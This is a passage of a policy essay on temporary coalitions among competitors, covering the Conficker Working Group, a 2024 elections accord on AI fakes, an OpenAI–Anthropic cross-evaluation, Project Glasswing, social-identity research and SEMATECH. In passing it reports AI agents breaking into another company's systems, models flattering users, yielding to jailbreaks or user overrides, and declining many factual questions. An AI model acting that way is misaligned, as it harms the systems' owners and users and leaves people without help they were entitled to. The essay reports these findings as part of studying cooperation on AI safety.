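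The Rendon Group describes the blocking as very successful despite a few errors. In March the coalition missed two or three domains (the report gives both numbers), and the malware's author used the gap to update some of the infected computers to the new version. The coalition had little room for error. If it had handled each domain correctly 99.99% of the time (an invented rate), it would still have had a 53% chance of missing at least one domain in a month at 250 domains a day. At 50,000 a day, it would have missed some almost every day. But each computer running the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so only about 1% of them would have contacted a single missed domain that day.

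On 1 April, after weeks of alarm in the press, nothing happened. A week later the botnet's author got around the blocks by passing an update directly from one infected computer to another. The update installed a fake antivirus program, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid for it. The group did not stop the author from making money out of the botnet. It may have prevented something much worse, and nearly all the members interviewed thought it had. But they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author ever planned a larger attack.

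They were much harsher about clean-up, which one called an "absolute failure". At least five million computers were still infected when The Rendon Group conducted its interviews. Asghari and colleagues later used the sinkhole records to follow infections in 62 countries until September 2014, and found that nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. Some countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and repair their computers, but these had no visible effect on the rate of clean-up. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

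The two results differed because the group could block the domains by persuading a hundred or so organisations, each with technical staff and the ability to do the blocking. Cleaning up meant reaching millions of owners, most of whom had noticed nothing wrong. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw no point in bothering customers about a botnet that nobody controlled any more. However, many of the same machines had also picked up a newer infection.

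The members wore out as well. Many had other full-time jobs and did this work at night and at weekends, and, as one put it, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". When asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort. They never began one piece of analysis that would have taken six months, because they expected the effort to be over by then. The vague end date caused problems here, although a known one can tempt members to cheat. Several members thought a handful of paid staff would have helped, and one believed that another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

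In February 2009 the members first discussed how to end their work, but they never settled the question. Some national operators later stopped blocking the newest version of Conficker, while the core group kept blocking the older ones. The coalition never really closed, but its work shrank to routine blocking and infection statistics. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an online archive of the group's documents, links to Shadowserver's pages for current infection counts.

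### The 2024 elections accord

More than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to hold elections in 2024. On 16 February, a group of technology companies announced a pledge about fake election material at the Munich Security Conference. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video or images that misrepresent candidates and officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. The 27 eventual signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, TikTok and the chip designer ARM.

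The companies that signed the accord promised eight steps. Each company would take some of them alone, such as assessing its own models for election risks or publishing its policies. Other steps were collective, such as sharing best practice and "exploring pathways" to share detection tools. Much of the other wording was also noncommittal. Companies would be "seeking to" detect deceptive content and would label AI-made material "as appropriate". The accord did not cover models meant mainly for business customers. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* observed that the vague terms and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to attract such a varied group of companies.

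The accord's signatories hardly divided the work among themselves. If Snap did nothing, Adobe could still keep all its promises. The accord had a deadline and a fairly clear goal, but its signatories didn't depend on one another, so they had no particular need for trust and no quick way to notice if one of them stopped trying.

In May 2024 Mark Warner, the chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the signatories, and 19 of 24 had answered by August, according to Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024). He welcomed the replies but complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how the companies enforced their policies (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024).

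The most thorough assessment is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It compares what companies told Warner, what they posted on the accord's website, and what they told the Center when asked directly in December 2024. It found that 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half posted an update on the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Center. Across all three sources, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Only Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times.

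These figures measure reporting more than conduct. The Center accepted each company's account without checking it because the accord gave outsiders no way to verify it and set no common measures. The Center also counted a missing report as a failure. A companion document, Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows that 65.5% of the worst ratings were for missing reports. The Center rated each of the three reporting opportunities separately, so a company that had answered Warner could still get the worst ratings for ignoring the Center's own request. Some companies may have done good work without describing it, but the signatories had also promised transparency, and not reporting was a failure to keep that promise.

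There is no direct evidence that AI fakes changed the result of a major election in 2024. This can't be credited to the accord, because nobody knows how many fakes the signatories stopped or how many they would have stopped without it.

The companies had committed to the eight steps only "through 2024", and the text contained no plan for a renewal or a final report. One signatory, TrueMedia, which ran a detector for fake images and recordings, closed in January 2025. In March 2026 Warner wrote to 17 companies asking for measures against manipulated media (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) and for public commitments before that year's US midterm elections (Warner, 2026). Eight of the 17, including Midjourney, Reddit and xAI, had never signed the accord, so a renewal by the 2024 members alone would no longer have covered the problem.

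### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic held a much smaller exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. No accident had prompted it. A lab that writes its own tests can miss the same weakness in every model it builds, but a rival's tests may catch it.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual external filters so that the tests would measure the models' own behavior. On 27 August 2025 the two companies published separate reports under almost the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

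Both companies reported some findings they might have preferred to leave out. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most of its measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Most of the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models declined less often and got more answers wrong.

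These results don't support a ranking, because each lab had designed its tests around its own models, which it knew far better than its rival's. Both labs warned against exact comparisons. The results were also already dated when the reports appeared, because OpenAI had since released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and the exercise included neither.

Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but would still allow access for safety testing. Their cooperation could survive this commercial dispute because the task was narrow enough for both companies to say exactly which uses it covered.

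Researchers at both companies said afterwards that they would like to do more of this. But the companies had called the exercise a pilot, and neither report set a date for a second round. Without a schedule, neither company tests the other's new models unless the two negotiate again.

### Project Glasswing

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The company judged that neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to the public. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use the model in the limited time before attackers had anything like it.

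Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April and pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model, plus about $4 million for the security of open-source software, according to the investment site Value the Markets (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* lists Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare among them. Partners could use the model only for defence. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and these organisations had to meet security requirements first (AI Brief's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing after early partners find 10,000 severe flaws*, 2026).

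Anthropic is at the center of the project. Each partner mostly searches its own code, so Google doesn't have to show Microsoft its flaws. The partners do share some tools, including instructions they have written for the model. They don't have to trust each other much, but they do have to place a good deal of trust in Anthropic, which controls the model and publishes most of the results.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table tracks the severe flaws from discovery to repair. The last two rows include some unvetted flaws because certain maintainers asked for reports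 immediately.

| Stage, open-source projects only | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Anthropic reasonably pointed out that the usual 90 days finders allow before publishing a flaw had not yet passed, and that maintainers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code had moved much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which uses a less capable model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

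In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to take its figures on trust. Anthropic can't safely publish every flaw as evidence, since disclosing an unpatched one helps attackers, but that doesn't excuse muddled totals. Anthropic later claimed 421 fixes and published a ledger of its findings. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the ledger after five months and could not reconcile it with the claimed total. The main list had 82 entries with a number in the standard public catalogue of flaws, while a separate list of those same entries had 70. VulnCheck criticized the record-keeping but still considered AI tools such as Claude very useful for finding flaws.

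The project was still growing when Anthropic last described its plans, and it has no fixed end date. Its natural end would come when Anthropic releases models of this class to everyone, because membership would then no longer bring special access. Anthropic intends to do this once it has better safeguards. Outside action could also end the project, since a coalition that relies on one company's model can suddenly lose its main tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* links to a company statement about a US export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

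### Which problems suit a temporary coalition

The coalitions did well at the work their members could finish by themselves. Registries could block domains, OpenAI and Anthropic could run tests, and Cloudflare could repair its own code. The work stalled when it depended on people outside the coalition, such as the owners of infected computers or the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A temporary coalition has no time to build influence over outsiders. If its plan depends on them, it should bring them in at the start and pay for their work where necessary, or settle for a smaller goal.

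The problem also needs a recognisable end. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on the models of six labs. A joint team could reproduce it, test repairs on all six and disband when the attack no longer works on any of them. Jailbreaks in general have no such end because people keep finding new ones, and neither do election fakes because there is always another election. Problems that keep coming back need a standing body, or at least a group that agrees in advance when it will meet again.

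Most members of the Conficker group didn't want a permanent organisation to handle every threat. They argued that each threat was different and that the next one would need other people. They wanted to keep the secure mailing lists, vetted contacts and agreed rules for sharing data that had let them start so fast. For AI labs, the Frontier Model Forum could similarly maintain the contacts and legal terms, and small teams could form under those terms for a month or a season.

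A coalition recruited from existing contacts leaves out everyone else. SRI International, a research institute, published an important analysis of Conficker in early February 2009, before anyone from SRI had joined the group. Another researcher, who joined more than a month late, recalled that "nobody invited us". Among AI companies, open-weight developers and Chinese labs are the most likely to go uninvited, and an attacker may well try their models next.

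Four cases is a small sample, and all four coalitions got far enough to leave a record. Coalitions that collapse early seldom do, so the real failure rate is probably higher than these cases suggest.

### How coalitions end

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to having a planned end. Each company ran its tests, published its findings and had no further duties. Ending this way is easiest when the coalition produces a document or a repair that others can use without its help. An end date matters less than the condition attached to it. The elections accord had an end date of 31 December 2024, but the danger it addressed continued after that.

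A coalition can instead become a standing body or hand its work to one. This partly happened with the scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, when the Frontier Model Forum issued its own framework after Anthropic and others had begun the work. Sometimes a coalition leaves behind only a rule. After Conficker, ICANN set up a formal process for registries to request fee waivers during an attack, so the next group will not have to negotiate them in an emergency. Moving the work to a standing body preserves experience and lets tired volunteers leave, but members can end up paying for an organisation that looks for new problems to justify itself. In February 2009, the Conficker group discussed taking on other malicious software but dropped the idea.

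Letting a coalition lapse silently is easiest for its members, which is probably why it is tempting. They don't have to announce a failure or argue about who should carry on. The harm falls on people who still believe that someone is protecting them. If the registries had quietly stopped blocking Conficker's domains in 2010, the worm's author could have regained control of millions of computers, and the first public sign might have been an attack. A lapsed pledge does less damage, but voters who remember the signing ceremony in Munich may not know that the promises have run out.

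The founders can prevent most of this on the first day, when it takes little effort. They need to write down what result will end the work, when they will review it if that result hasn't come, who will take over the data and any remaining duties, and who will tell the public. Within a month of forming, when it was already blocking 250 domains a day, the Conficker group first discussed how long to continue and how to finish, but it left both questions open.

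## Shared identity among competitors

Many members of the Conficker Working Group kept fighting the worm although nobody could order them to. Self-interest explains only part of this. Social psychologists would also point to shared identity, a sense of belonging to a group whose success members care about alongside their own or their firm's. Unlike swift trust, which changes only what people expect of strangers, shared identity can also change what people want, so it might sustain cooperation when incentives alone would not.

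### From "my firm" to "our field"

Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and therefore want those groups to do well. It takes very little to create such a group. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), Tajfel told 64 Bristol schoolboys that he was sorting them by how they guessed the number of dots on a screen, but he sorted them at random. He then had them divide small sums of money between other boys. Most favoured their own group, although they didn't know who was in it and couldn't give themselves anything.

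Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio later argued that the same habit can reduce rivalry if people redraw the boundary of the group. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 1989, pairs of three-person groups met to work on a problem. People who had been led to see themselves as one group of six liked the former outsiders better than people who still felt like two groups. Applied to AI labs, the mechanism has four steps:

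1. A common threat or goal ties the firms' fortunes together. For example, an agent that escapes from one lab may bring new laws down on all of them.
2. People recategorise one another. An engineer who used to think of "my firm" and its competitors starts to think of "our field", at least for this problem.
3. They give more weight to how the whole group does, so a rival's safer model counts as a partial success of their own.
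4. Informal sanctions become stronger, because criticism hurts more when it comes from people whose respect one wants.

How much the third step achieves depends on the game. Suppose each lab counts a fraction w of its rival's payoff as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lab with a cooperative rival gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by cheating, so it cooperates only if w is at least two-thirds. Few firms care that much about a competitor. In the assurance game, where cheating a cooperative rival brings only 2, a lab must be at least (1 − w)/(2 + 2w) confident that its rival will cooperate. That threshold is 50% when w is zero and 33% when w is one-fifth. Slight concern for a rival can therefore be enough to make a lab cooperate in an assurance game, even when it is far too weak to do so in a prisoner's dilemma.

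### What the experiments found

In 1954, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues ran the best-known study of common goals at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The 22 boys, aged about 11, spent roughly a week in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and then competed in a tournament for medals and penknives. They burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a stalled truck. Afterwards, the share of friends the boys chose from the other group had risen from about 6% to 36% among the Rattlers, and from about 8% to 23% among the Eagles.

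Sherif's study covered a single camp and had no comparison group. The tournament also ended before the joint tasks began, whereas labs would have to cooperate while still competing. Michael Billig objected in 1976 that the study really had three groups, and that the third, the staff, held all the power. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) draws on Sherif's papers to describe an earlier camp, in 1953, that he had abandoned. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and they would not turn on each other even when the adults tried to provoke them. That weakens Sherif's case that competition by itself breeds hostility. It also suggests that friendships formed early can survive a contest, which is encouraging for coalitions.

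Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer studied a problem closer to the one labs face in *Effects of Group Identity on Resource Use in a Simulated Commons Dilemma* (1984). In three laboratory experiments, participants took points from a shared pool that partly refilled between rounds, while the researchers gave them false reports of what the others were taking. In one experiment, students believed that some of the other players were elderly residents of the same town. The researchers stressed either the shared town or the difference in age. Participants took less when the researchers stressed the town, mainly once the pool was running low.

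John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes studied how discussion affects cooperation in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988). They divided 14 people at random into two groups of seven and gave everyone $6. Each person could keep the money or give it up, in which case the researchers doubled it and split it among the other six members of the group. If all seven gave, each got $12 instead of $6, but any one of them would have earned $6 more by keeping the money. In some sessions, the gift went to the other group instead.

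Dawes and the economist Richard Thaler summarised the results the same year. Without discussion, about 30% of participants gave. After talking within their group, about 70% gave if their own group would benefit, but usually fewer than 30% gave if the money went to the other group. Some participants remarked that the best outcome would be for their group to keep its money while the other group gave its own away. Discussion also lets people make promises, which might explain the increase without any change of identity. Orbell and colleagues found that promises were associated with more giving only in groups where everybody had made one.

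Later research supports a modest effect. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 results and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group by about 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if membership made no difference. Romano and colleagues (2021) studied more than 18,000 people in 42 countries and found the same preference for fellow nationals. Talking increases cooperation much more, by about one standard deviation in Balliet's 2010 review of communication in social dilemmas, and by more than that when people met face to face. A coalition should therefore get more cooperation from regular meetings between engineers than from a common name and logo.

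Researchers still disagree about why membership matters. Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune (2008) had people divide money and found that they favoured their own group only if the recipient would know they were both in it. That points to expectations and reputation more than affection. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, in *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009), found that membership also changes preferences. People matched with a member of their own group showed 47% more concern for a partner who had less than they did, and 93% less envy of one who had more. They were also 13% less likely to punish a partner's misbehaviour. This counts against the fourth step, because colleagues who identify with one another may forgive a breach that an outsider would report.

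### From people to firms

A firm has no feelings of belonging and acts through groups of people. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete harder with each other in these games than individuals do. Group members can support one another in a selfish choice, and each group expects the other to be selfish too. A product team deciding whether to warn a rival lab is in the same position, and its members' own pay and shares are at stake.

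The effect carries over best where one person can decide alone. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987) described engineers at American steel mills who routinely gave technical help to engineers at competing mills and expected help in return. They could do so because each favour was small and no executive had to approve it. Peter Ingram and Peter Roberts (2000) found that Sydney hotels earned more per room if their managers had friends at competing hotels. Part of the gain came from sharing information and referring guests to each other, and part probably came from weaker competition, at the guests' expense.

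Larger commitments need support beyond a shared identity. In the nuclear industry, a regulator reinforces peer pressure, and the American chipmakers that formed the SEMATECH consortium had public money as well as a common foreign rival.

### A field with overlapping careers

AI researchers had a professional community before most of today's labs existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, had six authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the Google authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Another author, John Schulman, left OpenAI for Anthropic and later moved to Thinking Machines. In 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to protect people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. Later that year researchers from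 the same three labs reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks.

Papers like these give researchers a reputation that doesn't depend on their employer. Someone who may work for a rival next year also has reason to treat its staff decently now. Researchers who move can also end up with a stake in two labs. In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, some of whom had gone to Anthropic, filed a court brief in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, took part even though, as he told Fortune (2025), a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI shares and he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

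But people also leave because they have fallen out. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it was being run, and the two companies' leaders still attack each other in public.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, was the largest public display of this community. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The statement warned that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing such research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it asked nothing of the signatories' employers.

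akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The table combines the first-day list with a count from the same evening that the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes. That count took its staff totals from LinkedIn.

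| Employer | Signatories on the first-day list | Share of staff, evening count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given |
| All others | 18 | Not given |

Google's share is probably too high, because the count seems to compare signatories from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The 18 others included people at Amazon and Microsoft, and thezvi noted that Musk's company was absent. So the signatories were a small minority of staff, and nearly half came from one lab. But they included senior leaders, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

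Seventy people left comments on the first day, and they disagreed on many points. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous and wanted only the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one made in a panic. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he feared regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI.

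The statement's wording was broad enough for all of them to sign. thezvi, who supported the statement, considered it deliberately ambiguous and thought that was the right way to win signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that it understated the danger. Both may be right, since a text that 1,000 people from rival firms can sign shows a government that they are worried but gives little guidance on what limit they would accept.

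The statement may also have worked without creating any shared identity. Schulman signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that the others want to slow down too, which is the logic of an assurance game. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to arrange the statement, so the community may not have organised itself.

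### The brief for Anthropic

A few months earlier, some of the same people had taken a rival's side in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. Within hours, employees of Google and OpenAI asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case.

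Thirty-seven engineers, researchers and other staff at Google and OpenAI signed the brief supporting Anthropic, according to the text of Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The signatories acted in a personal capacity, as both Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026) report. Gizmodo's headline wrongly credits the companies themselves, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* wrongly states that OpenAI and Google both signed. Companies were represented only indirectly, through a separate brief from TechNet and three other trade associations.

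In their brief, the employees used the language of recategorisation, warning that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole American industry and discourage open debate "in our field". Of the seven signatories Gizmodo names, at least four also signed "Pacing the Frontier", so a fairly small circle may be responsible for much of this effort to promote a shared identity. The employees also had a self-interested reason to defend Anthropic, since a government that can blacklist one lab for its views can do the same to another.

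On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government had acted illegally. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. A narrower case was still pending in an appeals court. The report does not connect the ruling to the employees' brief.

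### Where loyalty to the field runs out

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nolan reports that the deal seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses, but the deal stood. Peers imposed informal sanctions. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and the company's head of hardware resigned. Sam Altman criticised the government's treatment of Anthropic and admitted that his own deal had looked opportunistic. None of this returned the contract to Anthropic or bound OpenAI to Anthropic's limits.

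Employees can sometimes change what their company does. In 2018 their protests contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, and only similar refusals by their staff could have stopped it across the industry. Loyalty to the firm can also be stronger than loyalty to the field. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Owning company shares strengthens that loyalty, and a stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell.

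OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and by mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk were all saying that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Agreement among staff can make it easier for executives to take such a position in public, but it doesn't remove those obstacles.

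Unity may also depend on a common opponent. The labs' best-reported exchange of information is about Chinese companies that copy their models. In Orbell and colleagues' experiment, participants who talked among themselves became no more generous to the other group. Among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than rivalry between American labs, and his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. A coalition held together by fear of Chinese labs would have trouble admitting them, and it might weaken if the fear faded.

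A group doesn't need an enemy. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that people mostly favour their own group without trying to harm outsiders. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown that it wanted to collaborate on safety, and that he wanted to work with it. Amodei's September plan includes agreements with authoritarian governments, beginning with bans on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A shared danger could unite American and Chinese researchers as it unites rivals in California, though they have fewer former colleagues in common and their governments watch them more closely.

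A close-knit field can also silence people who disagree with it. A researcher who depends on the same few hundred colleagues for jobs, references and co-authors may hesitate to call their favourite safety method useless. Legal agreements add to the pressure. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, as The Hill reported. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" also withheld their names, even though two of the main employers supported the statement. The list of signatories can't show how many people disagreed and kept quiet.

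Dominic Packer argued in 2008 that members who identify strongly with a group are often the most willing to object when they think its norms are harming it, while less committed members stay silent or leave. The 2024 letter fits this argument, since its signatories wanted the labs to do better. According to Engadget, they asked the companies to accept open criticism, give up agreements that forbid it, not retaliate, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and the public. A coalition could write the same protections into its terms and extend them to anyone who reports a fellow member's breach. That would partly offset the leniency Chen and Li found among people who see themselves as one group.

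## Reviewing a coalition's aims together

Engineers who feel loyal to their whole field can still spend years on the wrong problem. Joint reappraisal is meant to prevent this. Members review whether the coalition's aims and terms still fit, and change them by agreement.

Coalitions need such reviews partly because members join for different reasons. One lab may want early warning of attacks, another a say in future standards, and a third a better reputation. If the founding text is vague enough for all three to sign, these differences stay hidden until members have to spend money. The problem can also change faster than the charter. When four labs founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, much of the worry was about what chatbots might tell people. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

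Agreeing on a change is harder than noticing that one is needed. Suppose three labs consider moving their joint budget from testing chatbots to testing agents. Compared with the present work, the change is worth 6 to the first lab, 3 to the second and −2 to the third. The group would gain 7, but under a unanimity rule the third lab will block the change. The other two can win it over by paying at least 2 of its dues. That only works if they can tell how much the third lab would lose, and that lab has a reason to exaggerate.

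### Two models of how alliances change

Peter Smith Ring and Andrew Van de Ven set out one model in *Developmental Processes of Cooperative Interorganizational Relationships* (1994). They describe a cycle of negotiation, commitment and execution, which partners assess as they go. Each stage has a formal and an informal side. If three labs plan a common test for AI agents, it might run as follows:

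1. **Negotiation.** The labs bargain over costs and over who may see the results. Their staff also form a view of one another's motives.
2. **Commitment.** The labs sign a contract. They also reach unwritten understandings, for instance that nobody will use a rival's bad result in a sales pitch.
3. **Execution.** The labs run the tests, and the engineers get to know one another as people as well as job titles.
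4. **Assessment.** At every stage, each lab asks whether the work is worth its cost (efficiency) and whether the others are treating it fairly (equity).

A lab that finds the coalition both beneficial and fair will probably agree to a more ambitious next round. Otherwise, it may renegotiate, do less or leave. A lab that benefits from the coalition may still leave if it considers the arrangement unfair. Staff turnover is also a risk, because unwritten understandings may be lost when the people who reached them change jobs.

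The article is theoretical and draws on earlier research rather than new data. *Testing a Life-Cycle Theory of Cooperative Interorganizational Relationships* later tested one of its propositions, along with four from an older theory, on more than 1,500 resellers' relationships with manufacturers. Trust and harmony were no higher in the mature phase than while the partners were still building up the relationship. Resellers and manufacturers aren't rivals, but the result is a reason not to assume that a coalition will become more trusting simply by getting older.

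Yves Doz built the other model from case studies. *The evolution of cooperation in strategic alliances*, first published in 1996, follows two projects in one alliance over time and then four more in two other alliances. In the successful projects, the partners went through repeated rounds of learning, re-evaluation and readjustment. They learned about their environment, the task, the process of working together, and each other's skills and goals. What they learned changed their view of the alliance, and they then changed its terms.

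The failing projects hardly changed. In some, the partners learned little. In others, they understood what was wrong but didn't change their behavior, or they grew frustrated because the alliance had not met their expectations. Doz traces much of the difference to the start of an alliance, when early arrangements can either set routines that nobody later questions or leave room for learning.

Six projects are too few to show how often this happens. The causation could also run the other way, since partners have more reason to put effort into adjusting a project that is going well. Two firms can also renegotiate by talking directly, while a coalition of six or fourteen needs a procedure. The semiconductor industry offers a larger case with better records.

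### SEMATECH's first plan

In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Motorola, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Japanese firms were taking over the memory chip market, mainly because they were better at making the chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, reports in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American plants got 80–90% of their silicon wafers through the production line intact, compared with 98% at Japanese plants. SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid about half.

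SEMATECH's members disagreed about its aim before it had started. A trade report in Tech Monitor describes an argument at a meeting of the chip industry's association. Intel wanted SEMATECH to make a simple chip in large volumes, which it saw as the only real way to prove a new manufacturing method. IBM opposed this, and the members settled on low volumes.

SEMATECH planned two production lines in Austin, Texas, one using memory technology from IBM and the other from AT&T. According to Moore, some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on the lines and made little progress. It also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running at full volume, much as Intel had argued. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) explains that SEMATECH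 could hardly do so because its charter barred it from making commercial products.

Secrecy was the deeper obstacle, because a chipmaker's process technology, the recipe by which it turns wafers into chips, was a large part of its advantage over the other members. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, conclude that SEMATECH changed direction mainly because its members were reluctant to share these recipes. Members also kept their best engineers at their own companies. The consortium could not find a chief executive until Robert Noyce, another founder of Intel, took the job almost by default.

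### From making chips to helping suppliers

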